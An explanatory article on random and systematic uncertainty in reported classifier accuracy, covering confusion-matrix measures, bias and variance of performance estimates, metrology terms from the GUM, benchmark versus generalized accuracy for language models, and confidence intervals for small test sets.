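# Random and systematic uncertainty in reported classifier performance

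## What are random and systematic uncertainty in a classifier's measured performance?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a patient to "diseased" or "healthy", or a satellite pixel to "forest" or "cropland". Its developers first train it with an algorithm that adjusts its internal parameters using cases whose class they already know. They then test it on other cases and count how often its output matches the reference label, which is the class the testers take as correct (from a biopsy or a field survey, for example). The resulting score, such as 88% correct, is the observed performance, but a doctor or regulator usually wants to know how well the classifier will perform on the cases it is used on in practice.

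Random uncertainty arises because the test cases are a chance sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. Systematic uncertainty is doubt about an offset built into the study, which every repetition of the study would reproduce. For example, the test cases may be easier than those in practice, or the reference labels may contain mistakes.

### The confusion matrix and its measures

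Testers usually begin with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the reference labels with the classifier's predictions. Here is an invented example for 100 patients.

| | Classifier answers "diseased" | Classifier answers "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: diseased | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Reference label: healthy | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all answers that are correct, (36 + 52)/100 = 0.88. Sensitivity is the fraction of diseased patients whom the classifier labels diseased, 36/40 = 0.90, and specificity is the fraction of healthy patients whom it labels healthy, 52/60 = 0.87. The predictive values are calculated from the columns of the table instead of the rows. Of the 44 patients labeled diseased, 36 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 0.82. Of the 56 labeled healthy, 52 are healthy, so the negative predictive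 value is 0.93.

Patients who have received a test result care about its predictive value, which depends on how common the disease is. In the table, 40% of patients have the disease. If only 1% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 0.06. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) worked with a classifier that recognises five types of cell from their Raman spectra (patterns of scattered laser light). They reported no predictive values because they had measured roughly equal numbers of each type, not the proportions found in patients.

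The measures also rest on different numbers of cases. In the table, sensitivity is based on 40 patients and accuracy on 100, so the sensitivity is less certain. In small tests the counts in the matrix are uncertain, and *Classifier uncertainty* points out that every measure derived from them is uncertain too. Specificity can also mislead when there are many classes, because "not this class" includes many easy cases. Beleites and colleagues calculated that pure guessing among their five cell types would give a specificity between 0.77 and 0.85 but a sensitivity of about 0.20.

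### Testing as a measurement

Beleites and colleagues describe testing a classifier as a measurement of its performance, with systematic and random uncertainty like any other measurement. The first step is therefore to define what the test is supposed to measure. The standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), known as the GUM, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The committee calls the quantity to be measured the measurand and asks for a definition as detailed as the required accuracy demands. For example, giving the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, which don't matter if the length is given only to the nearest millimetre.

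For a classifier, the measurand is the target performance, which is the score of a stated model or method on a stated population of use. The same test results can be used to estimate different targets. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two targets for tests of large language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in a test set, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals (ranges built to cover the true value at a stated rate) are wider for generalized accuracy because they include the uncertainty from the selection of test questions. Some pairs of models in NIST's comparison may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy, even though both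 analyses use the same answers.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Write T for the target performance and P for the observed performance. T is a fixed number that nobody knows. P varies from one repetition of the study to the next: as *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) has it, any estimate of an error rate is a function of a finite data set and therefore a random variable. Let E[ ] denote the average over endless repetitions. Then

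bias = E[P] − T

variance = E[(P − E[P])²]

The square root of the variance is the standard error. Bias is how far the average repetition lies from the target, and variance is how much the repetitions scatter around their own average. To combine the two, split the error of a single study into P − T = (P − E[P]) + (E[P] − T) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because the first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant. What remains is

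mean squared error = E[(P − T)²] = bias² + variance

and its square root gives the typical distance between a reported score and the truth.

Suppose a classifier's target accuracy is 0.80, but the test's design yields 0.88 on average, a bias of 0.08. For n independent cases, the variance of the fraction correct is p(1 − p)/n, where p is 0.88. One team tests 100 cases, and another tests 10,000 with the same design.

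| Independent test cases | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error | 95% interval centred on 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.0325 | 0.0863 | 0.816 to 0.944 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.0801 | 0.874 to 0.886 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the standard error tenfold but the typical distance from the truth by only about 7%. Once the test has more than about 17 cases, the squared bias is larger than the variance, and adding cases of the same kind brings the result very little closer to the truth.

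The larger study is worse in one respect, because in practice its 95% interval never contains the true value, 0.80. The observed score in a study of 100 cases varies around 0.88, and when 86 or fewer answers are correct, as happens in roughly three studies in ten, the 95% interval (about two standard errors either side) reaches down to 0.80. With 10,000 cases, the observed score would have to fall more than 20 standard errors below its average before the interval reached 0.80. Both intervals are correctly calculated 95% intervals for E[P], not for T.

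### Effects, corrections, and Type A and Type B evaluation

Neither team can detect the 0.08 from its own data. The GUM distinguishes error from uncertainty, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Error is the difference between a result and the value of the measurand, and nobody can know it exactly. Uncertainty describes the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what one knows. A result can have a large uncertainty and, by luck, almost no error.

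JCGM attributes errors to random effects, which make repeated observations vary, and systematic effects, which shift them together. If experimenters recognise a systematic effect, they can estimate its size and correct for it, and the uncertainty of the corrected result then includes the uncertainty of the correction. An unrecognised effect still contributes to the error, but the stated uncertainty cannot account for it. Suppose a test design inflates a classifier's score by about 0.08. A team unaware of this would report 0.88 plus or minus 0.006, while a team that knew could subtract the 0.08 and report 0.80, with an allowance for not knowing the 0.08 precisely.

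The GUM also sorts uncertainty components into Type A and Type B, according to how they were evaluated. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of a series of observations. A Type B evaluation uses any other information. Examples in JCGM's *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* include calibration certificates, published values and limits deduced from personal experience. JCGM rejects the common reading of the two types as new names for random and systematic.

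The uncertainty from a systematic effect can be evaluated as either Type A or Type B. *Treatment of random and systematic effects*, part of an online course on chemical measurement, gives the example of a 10 ml pipette whose mark may sit slightly too high or too low. The effect is systematic because every volume the pipette delivers is off by the same amount. A chemist who relies on the manufacturer's limits of ±0.03 ml, and treats every value within them as equally likely, gets a standard uncertainty of 0.017 ml, which is a Type B evaluation. A chemist who calibrates the pipette by repeated measurement finds an actual volume of 10.006 ml, corrects for it, and is left with an uncertainty of 0.0018 ml from the scatter of the calibration, which is a Type A evaluation of the correction for the same effect.

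The same combinations occur in classifier tests. Mistakes in the reference labels can shift a score in one direction no matter how many cases are tested. The testers might take the likely rate of mistakes from the literature (Type B), or have experts relabel a random sample of the test cases and analyse the disagreements (Type A). Someone who plans a study by putting a guessed accuracy into p(1 − p)/n, before any test results exist, is making a Type B evaluation of a random effect.

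*Random and systematic effects revisited* (2024), from the same course, allows a Type A evaluation of a systematic effect only if the effect becomes random in the long run. JCGM's wording is broader and fits the relabelling case better, because wrong labels in a fixed test set stay wrong indefinitely.

### Repeating the study, and with what drawn afresh

Whether an effect is systematic or random depends on the set of results under consideration. A laboratory that determines concentrations by titration may prepare a new batch of titrant, the reagent solution, every week. If this week's batch is slightly too strong, all of this week's results shift the same way. Over a year, the laboratory uses about fifty batches, some too strong and some too weak, and the shifts scatter. As *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* explains, the titrant's concentration is a systematic effect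 within the week and a random one in the long term.

For this reason, NIST's general guidance on measurement, *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, cautions that "random uncertainty" and "systematic uncertainty" can mislead as general terms, and offers the more careful "component of uncertainty arising from a random effect". The short terms are harmless as long as the writer states what would be newly sampled if the study were repeated.

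Suppose a classifier of cultured cells has an accuracy that varies between culture batches, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the target, and a team draws all its test cells from one batch. The batch's offset counts as bias if repeating the study means taking fresh cells from that batch, because the same offset returns every time, but as variance if it means growing a new batch each time, because the offset then changes. Averaged over the batches the team might have used, the mean squared error is the same under both definitions, with 0.05² moving from the squared-bias term to the variance term. Cells from a single batch carry no information about how batches differ, so the team can't estimate the 0.05 from those data. Testing equal numbers of cells from 25 independent batches would let the team estimate the variation between batches and would reduce its contribution to 0.05/√25 =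 0.01.

Real batch differences can be much larger than this. When Beleites and colleagues trained and tested a model on spectra from the same batches, its sensitivity for MCF-7, a line of breast cancer cells, was 0.91. The sensitivity was 0.31 when they tested on batches that were not used in training.

The same question comes up when one language model grades another's output, as is now common, because the grade depends on which model acts as judge and how the researchers word its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because researchers want conclusions about all the items and wordings they might have used. He treats the judge as fixed, because researchers usually choose it on purpose. In his analysis of 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences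 among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding test items does not average out the peculiarities of a single judge, so in Messing's simulations conventional 95% intervals covered the true value less often as the number of items grew, as with the 100 and 10,000 cases above. He recommends averaging over several judges or reporting, next to the score, how much it changes with the judge.

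### Other uses of the same words

"Bias" and "variance" also name two properties of a learning method, which can confuse people who know both fields. In the bias-variance trade-off, a rigid method misses real structure in the data (bias), while a flexible one fits chance patterns in its particular training set (variance). Bias, variance and an irreducible part together make up the method's prediction error. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) extends this decomposition to errors in the data. These quantities determine how good a classifier is, whereas the bias of a performance estimate concerns how far off a report of that quality is.

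A classifier can perform poorly and still have its performance measured accurately. Beleites and colleagues trained two models on the same very large set of simulated spectra and tested both on tens of thousands more. One model, which first compressed each spectrum to ten numbers, reached a sensitivity of 0.72 for a difficult type of cell, while the other, without the compression, reached 0.91. The gap is bias in the learning sense, but 0.72 is still an accurate measurement of a limited model. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) clarifies a similar case in Fukunaga's textbook analysis, where "bias" means the performance that a classifier loses by training on a finite sample instead of an infinite one. The learning and measurement vocabularies overlap when the target is a method rather than one finished model, because variation between training sets then adds to the random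 uncertainty of the score.

In public debate, a biased classifier is usually one that treats some groups worse than others. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, classify freedom from bias and fairness as socio-technical and social characteristics, separate from technical ones such as reliability. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that statisticians tend to use "bias" for any systematic deviation from the truth. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 for one group and 0.75 for another. A sound test reports both figures correctly, so the unfairness is a finding rather than a measurement error. The gap becomes a source of measurement bias if the first group makes up 90% of the test cases but only half of the population in which the classifier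 is used. The test then gives an overall accuracy of 0.93, while the accuracy in that population is 0.85.

A single prediction also has an uncertainty, such as how sure one can be that a given pixel is forest. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, express it by giving every possible class a probability. If one number is needed, they condense the probabilities into a statistic that is zero when a single class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. They had to propose a framework because the GUM deals almost entirely with quantities, and "forest" has no magnitude. The current international vocabulary of metrology uses "examination" rather than "measurement" for such properties. Accuracy is a fraction of cases and therefore has a magnitude, so standard errors and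 corrections make sense for it but not for the classes.

Bilson and colleagues' own land-cover study contains both kinds of uncertainty. They trained a model on a tenth of about 189,000 labelled pixels in a satellite image of part of Scotland from June 2020, and tested it on about 170,000 pixels from that year and from June 2021. The stated uncertainty of the predictions was close to zero for most pixels, though it was higher in 2021. The model misclassified 1.2% of the test pixels in 2020 and 5.7% in 2021. If the pixels were independent, the standard error of the 2020 figure would be about 0.03 percentage points, but the real one is larger because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Using the 2020 test to estimate the error rate for 2021 would have given a figure 4.5 percentage points too low.

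## What does a single accuracy figure assume?

Suppose a company announces that its classifier for a disease is "94% accurate" because it correctly classified 470 of 500 test patients. The claim could be about the trained model that the company tested, or about the training method, which would have produced a slightly different model from other data. It could cover only those 500 patients or all patients like them, and only the hospital that supplied them or every hospital that might buy the classifier. Each reading refers to a different target performance, and 94% can be nearly right for one and badly wrong for another.

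Accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, calls this assumption arbitrary and suspects it is rarely appropriate. The boundary between classes can also be arbitrary. For example, banks commonly define default as falling three months behind with repayments. If they changed this to four months, some of a classifier's correct predictions would become wrong, although the classifier had not changed.

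### A trained model or a learning method

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to illustrate the difference between the accuracy of a classifier and that of a learning algorithm. One company trains a classifier once and builds it into an instrument for classifying blood cells, so its customers need to know the accuracy of that classifier. Another company sells an email program with a junk filter that contains a learning algorithm, which retrains on the messages each user flags. For the junk filter, the useful figure is the average accuracy of the classifiers the algorithm will produce.

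Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) define both quantities formally in *Cross-validation*, using error instead of accuracy. Err_XY is the expected error, on new cases, of the model fitted to one particular training set, where X is the inputs and Y is the known answers. Err is the average of Err_XY over all training sets of the same size. In their view, someone deploying a specific model cares most about Err_XY, while a researcher comparing algorithms may care about Err.

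With plenty of data, researchers can estimate Err_XY simply by testing the finished model on cases they set aside. With little data, they usually turn to cross-validation, in which they split the data repeatedly, train on one part, test on the rest and average the scores. They are then testing surrogate models, each trained on only part of the data, and never the finished model. Dietterich points out that researchers who do this are evaluating their algorithm instead of their classifier.

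Bates and colleagues proved that, in linear regression by least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation score gives no information about whether chance noise in the answers has produced an unusually poor model. The finished model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values. For a given set of inputs, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, but *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* cites earlier work in which cross-validation scores also tracked the performance of individual trained models poorly.

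*Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* goes further and argues that the average over training sets is the right target for a diagnostic technology, even when its developers call their classifier "frozen". Developers keep adding data and retraining, so performance can drift outside an interval calculated for one version. The paper's example is a model that predicted survival in follicular lymphoma. Its developers trained it on 95 biopsy specimens and found a highly significant association with survival in 96 others. When Tibshirani swapped the two sets, the same procedure did not produce the model, and his further analyses suggested that the original result was due to chance, which the independent test set had not revealed. The argument is strong for a technology still in development, but weaker for a product like Dietterich's blood-cell instrument, whose buyers all get the same classifier.

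### Four differences between the reported and the target score

The distance between the observed performance P and the target performance T can be written as a sum of four differences:

P − T = (P − A) + (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − T)

The table defines the intermediate scores A, B and C and gives invented values for the company's classifier. In the table, the 94% is interpreted as a claim about the method.

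| Score | Value | Difference from the next row | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: observed on the 500 test patients | 0.94 | +0.01 | Finite test sample |
| A: same trained model and same procedure, averaged over endless draws of test patients | 0.93 | +0.01 | This trained model against the average |
| B: average of A over fresh training runs | 0.92 | +0.02 | Validation procedure |
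| C: average under a faultless procedure, with the same source of patients and the same labels | 0.90 | +0.05 | Data set: its labels and population |
| T: average for the patients met in use, with correct labels | 0.85 | | |

The company knows only P. The 95% confidence interval for P, roughly 0.92 to 0.96, accounts only for the finite size of the test sample. If repeating the study means drawing new test patients and training again, P − A and A − B both average to zero over the repetitions, and their variances add up to the variance of P. B − C and C − T stay the same in every repetition, and their sum is the bias, here 0.07.

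A and B both reflect any faults in the procedure. For instance, if the developers tuned their model on the test patients, the score would be inflated each time they repeated the study, so the inflation is part of B − C and not due to chance. The sizes of B − C and C − T can depend on which faults one imagines correcting first, but their sum does not. The two differences can also have opposite signs. Leakage, meaning information that reaches the model in development but would not be available in use, tends to raise a score, while label errors tend to lower it, so a study with both problems may report a score close to the true one by accident.

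When a claim is about the finished model, T is that model's accuracy, and A − B drops out if the testers evaluated that model. If they used cross-validation instead, the difference in accuracy between the finished model and the average one remains as an error that their results do not show.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and retested existing classifiers. They wrote each change in score as a similar sum of an adaptivity gap (from tuning models on the old test set), a distribution gap (from unintended differences between the old and new images) and a generalization gap (from the random draw of new images). The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new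 images, the random draw accounts for about one percentage point at most, so nearly all of the drop must come from the other two gaps. One model's scores could not separate those two, so the researchers compared many models before attributing the drop mainly to differences between the old and new images.

### The assumptions behind the figure

Quoting P as if it were T assumes that all four differences are negligible. Beleites and colleagues note that testers usually make several of the necessary assumptions without stating them. In the table, the "usual interval" is calculated from the number of test cases and the fraction correct. A learning curve plots performance against the number of training cases, and it is flat when extra cases no longer help.

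| Assumption | Difference affected if it fails | Usual direction of error | Would the usual interval reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases are independent | Finite test sample | No shift on average, but the interval is too narrow | No; testers must calculate it from patients or batches |
| Test cases represent the population of use | Data set | Score too high | No |
| Reference labels are correct | Data set | Too low if mistakes are random; too high if the classifier shares them | No |
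| Surrogate models are stable | Trained model against the average | Either way, with more scatter | No, but repeated cross-validation can |
| Learning curve is flat | Validation procedure | Score too low | No |
| Test set is untouched during development | Validation procedure | Score too high | No |
| Class frequencies are the same in use | Data set | Either way | No |

The interval does not reveal these problems because it is calculated only from the number of correct answers and the number of test items, and the calculation is the same whether or not the number of correct answers is inflated.

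Labelling mistakes that are random from case to case can still produce a systematic error in the accuracy score. Dietterich lists random mislabelling among the sources of random variation, which is reasonable for any single case. But if 2% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 98%, however many cases the testers add.

Class frequencies can raise or lower accuracy. If the company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and half of the 500 patients had the disease, its accuracy is 94%. In a population where one patient in ten has the disease, the same classifier would be 97% accurate, but a program that labeled everyone healthy would be 90% accurate.

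Researchers can partly check some of the assumptions. For the learning curve, Dietterich suggests repeating cross-validation with even smaller training sets to see how quickly performance falls, although this cannot directly show performance at the full size. Representative sampling is harder to check from within a study, and Hand suspects that the assumption fails more often than it holds. Survey statisticians use a framework called total survey error to identify what could go wrong at each step from study design to finished statistic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes its extension to machine learning and notes that the more theoretical literature in statistics and machine learning mostly ignores how people design and collect data.

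### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Developers compare language models on fixed sets of questions called benchmarks, so it matters a good deal whether a score describes only those questions or all similar ones. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, which older classifiers mostly don't do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from having one set of questions instead of another equally good set.

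Only prediction noise matters to someone who cares only about the questions in the set. Wang's examples are a list of specific open research problems and a driving theory test with published questions. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so data noise matters too. Suppose two models each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The second is certainly better on those questions, but the difference is little evidence that it is better at true-or-false questions in general, because the choice of questions alone gives the number correct a standard deviation of about 5.

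The formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two kinds of noise combine. Miller imagines that the n questions are a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of questions. Let x be a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, σ² the variance of its answers to that question, and K the number of times the testers ask each question. The variance of the average score is then

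(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where Var(x) is the variance between questions and E[σ²] the average variance within a question. For a claim about the fixed n questions, Var(x) drops out. In Miller's worked example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) equal to 1/12 and E[σ²] equal to 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard errors come to:

| Times each question is asked | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
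|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.029 |

Testers can measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions as precisely as they want by asking those questions repeatedly. But if they use the result to estimate accuracy on all similar questions, the standard error can't fall below 0.029 unless they add new questions.

Psychologists also have to choose whether to treat the items in a questionnaire or test as fixed or as a sample. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) examines 889 data sets using only estimators that treat items as fixed, and warns that its results are plausibly optimistic for anyone who wants to generalise to other items. It also cites reanalyses of randomised trials in which treating items as a sample added enough uncertainty to change the conclusions.

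NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (on all similar questions) and argues that evaluators should state which one they mean. It uses the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares three methods of analysis on GPQA-Diamond. All three give similar accuracies, but their confidence intervals differ in width.

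The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this gives intervals that are too wide, because the standard deviation includes differences between questions, which are irrelevant when the questions are fixed. In the first row of the table above, this method would give 0.050 instead of the correct 0.041. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals are valid, but evaluators can narrow them by running more trials per question.

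The third method, a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Other fields have used such models for a long time, though AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form, with p as the probability of a correct answer,

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the language model + effect of the question

The question effects, which represent difficulty, are treated as random draws, usually from a normal distribution. Averaging p over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, and if they are badly wrong, the narrower interval is no improvement. In this simple form, the question effects must roughly follow the assumed distribution, ability and question effects must add on the logarithmic scale, and answers must be independent given both. NIST found that the GLMM agreed with the simpler methods when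 it was well specified, and notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

A GLMM also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and language models may do badly on different questions, or that the writers' ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

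The statistical model also splits the variance into between-question and within-question parts, which can distinguish tasks whose scores look identical. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is valid). They answered each penguin question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. Single right-or-wrong answers with an average of 0.83 have a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so if one part is larger, the other must be smaller. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the Formal Fallacies score more than that of the penguin score, which would need new questions.

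Generalized accuracy still assumes that the benchmark's items represent the wider set. Miller describes the super-population as hypothetical and unseen, and in practice it consists of whatever questions the same writers might equally well have produced. If a chemist's own questions are longer or vaguer than those in GPQA-Diamond, the generalized accuracy can be wrong for that chemist by any amount, and its interval will not reflect the error. This error belongs to C − T, the data-set difference. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing generative AI, states the same limit on its own results. Its intervals apply only to the kind of conversations that its test design generates, and collecting more of them narrows the estimate for that kind alone. Messing's breakdown of variance likewise excludes whether the judges are correct and whether the items cover what the benchmark is meant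 to measure, because answering those questions requires data from outside the evaluation.

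## How large is the random error from a finite test set?

The company in the last section classified 470 of its 500 test patients correctly. The usual interval around that score covers only the random error from testing those patients rather than others. This error is the easiest one in a reported score to calculate, because it depends on little more than the number of test cases.

Let p be the probability that the model classifies a randomly drawn case correctly, and let U be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of U is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of U² is also p, so

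Var(U) = E[U²] − (E[U])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The blog 37steps, which covers pattern recognition, sets out the remaining steps. The variances of independent quantities add, so the number of correct answers among n cases has variance np(1 − p). The observed fraction correct, written p̂, is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n

The derivation requires a fixed model, so it leaves out variation from retraining. It also requires independent cases, so ten spectra from one patient can't be counted as ten independent cases. The cases do not have to be equally difficult, however. If the model is right 99% of the time on half of the patients and 81% of the time on the other half, it has a 90% chance of being right on a randomly drawn patient, and the formula holds with p = 0.90.

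The standard error, the square root of the variance, shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For a true error rate of 5%, 37steps gives a standard error of 0.069 with 10 cases, which is larger than the error rate. It falls to 0.022 with 100 cases, 0.0069 with 1,000 and 0.0022 with 10,000.

### Four intervals for the same counts

Nobody knows p, so testers have to work back from p̂ to the values of p that could plausibly have produced it. The Wald interval simply puts p̂ in place of p in the formula for the standard error:

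p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| is at most 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). With z = 1.96, solving for p gives the limits

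(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval does not use the normal approximation. If the model got k of n cases right, the lower limit is the value of the true accuracy p at which the probability of k or more correct answers is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. When k equals n, the upper limit is 1.

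A Bayesian interval is based on a probability distribution for p. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test, then after k correct answers out of n, p follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The interval can be the middle 95% of this distribution. Given the starting assumption, p lies inside the interval with 95% probability. For a confidence interval, 95% is instead how often the method would produce an interval containing p over repeated tests.

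| Correct answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.839 to 1.000 | 0.832 to 1.000 | 0.839 to 0.999 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.769 to 1.031 | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.683 to 0.988 | 0.696 to 0.970 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.841 to 0.959 | 0.826 to 0.945 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.825 to 0.944 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.881 to 0.919 | 0.880 to 0.917 | 0.880 to 0.918 | 0.880 to 0.917 |

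The choice of interval method hardly matters with 1,000 cases, but it does with 20. If 18 of the 20 are correct, the Wald interval extends above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy. If all 20 are correct, the interval has zero width because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. Yet a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 would get all 20 right in about 12% of such tests, and one with a true accuracy of 0.95 in about 36%.

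When a sample happens to contain few mistakes, or none in the extreme case, the score is too high and the estimated standard error is too small, so the Wald interval is too narrow. This lowers its coverage, the share of repeated tests whose interval contains the true value. For a true accuracy of 0.95 and 20 test cases, the binomial probabilities give a coverage of only 64% for the nominal 95% Wald interval, compared with 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 98% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

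Experiments with real classifiers show the same order. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, took the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from these distributions, so they knew the true accuracy each interval should contain. With ten cases, the Wilson interval had a median coverage close to 95%. The Wald interval did poorly, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. The median interval was about 0.5 wide, however, so ten cases are too few even when coverage is correct.

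### Sensitivity, specificity, F1 and AUC

The n in the formula is the denominator of the measure being estimated. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2024) gives standard errors for the common measures. The table applies them to the 100 invented patients from the first section, 40 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Fraction | Value | Standard error |
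|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88 of 100 patients | 0.88 | 0.032 |
| Sensitivity | 36 of 40 with the disease | 0.90 | 0.047 |
| Specificity | 52 of 60 without it | 0.87 | 0.044 |
| Positive predictive value | 36 of 44 labeled diseased | 0.82 | 0.058 |
| Negative predictive value | 52 of 56 labeled healthy | 0.93 | 0.034 |

The total size of a test set can therefore be misleading. *Classifier uncertainty* reanalyses a published classifier that estimates whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, which prosecutors in some countries may treat as evidence of trafficking. Its developers tested it on 34 samples, and it correctly classified all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of the 8 low-purity ones. The 95% Bayesian interval for its accuracy is 89% to almost 100% on high-purity samples, but 43% to 95% on low-purity ones. Misclassifying a low-purity sample could lead to a false accusation, and because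 the interval extends below 50%, it is possible, though unlikely, that the classifier gets most low-purity samples wrong.

The binomial formula does not apply to the F1 score or the AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the mistakes. For the 100 patients it is 72/84, or 0.86. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends on pairs of patients, and each patient appears in many pairs.

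For such measures, testers often use the bootstrap. They draw 100 patients at random from the 100 test patients, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate F1 for this sample and repeat the process about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the percentile bootstrap interval, here about 0.77 to 0.93. The same method works for AUC as long as each patient's score and reference label stay together.

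The bootstrap can only reuse the cases it has. If a classifier got all 20 test cases right, every resample is also perfect, and the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. In simulations with up to 100 cases, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than their nominal rate. A Bayesian interval based on the four cells of the confusion matrix came much closer to that rate.

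André and colleagues are more favourable to the bootstrap. They judged the percentile version the most robust across the measures they studied, but found that a version that corrects for bias and skewness did better for AUC and F1 in small samples. The two studies are compatible, because André and colleagues also found that coverage improved with sample size and failed mostly in test sets with very unequal classes. Measures that average over classes needed larger test sets to become reliable. Accuracy needed about 50 cases for a coverage of roughly 94%, whereas balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, needed about three times as many.

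### How many cases to test

The same formulas can be solved for the test size that gives a desired precision. *Classifier uncertainty* gives the rule of thumb that a 95% interval is at most about 2/√n wide, which is four times the standard error in the worst case, p = 0.5. By this rule, an interval 0.10 wide requires 400 test cases. Reporting an accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point would require several million.

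Higher accuracies take fewer cases to estimate with the same precision. Beleites and colleagues calculated Bayesian intervals for their cell classifier. If it recognised 90 of 100 leukocytes (white blood cells), the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.83 to 0.94. Leukocytes are fairly easy to recognise, so 0.83 would be quite bad and 0.94 quite good, but 100 cells are too few to distinguish them. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.10 would take 141 cells at an expected sensitivity of 0.90, or 153 if the sensitivity turned out to be 0.89.

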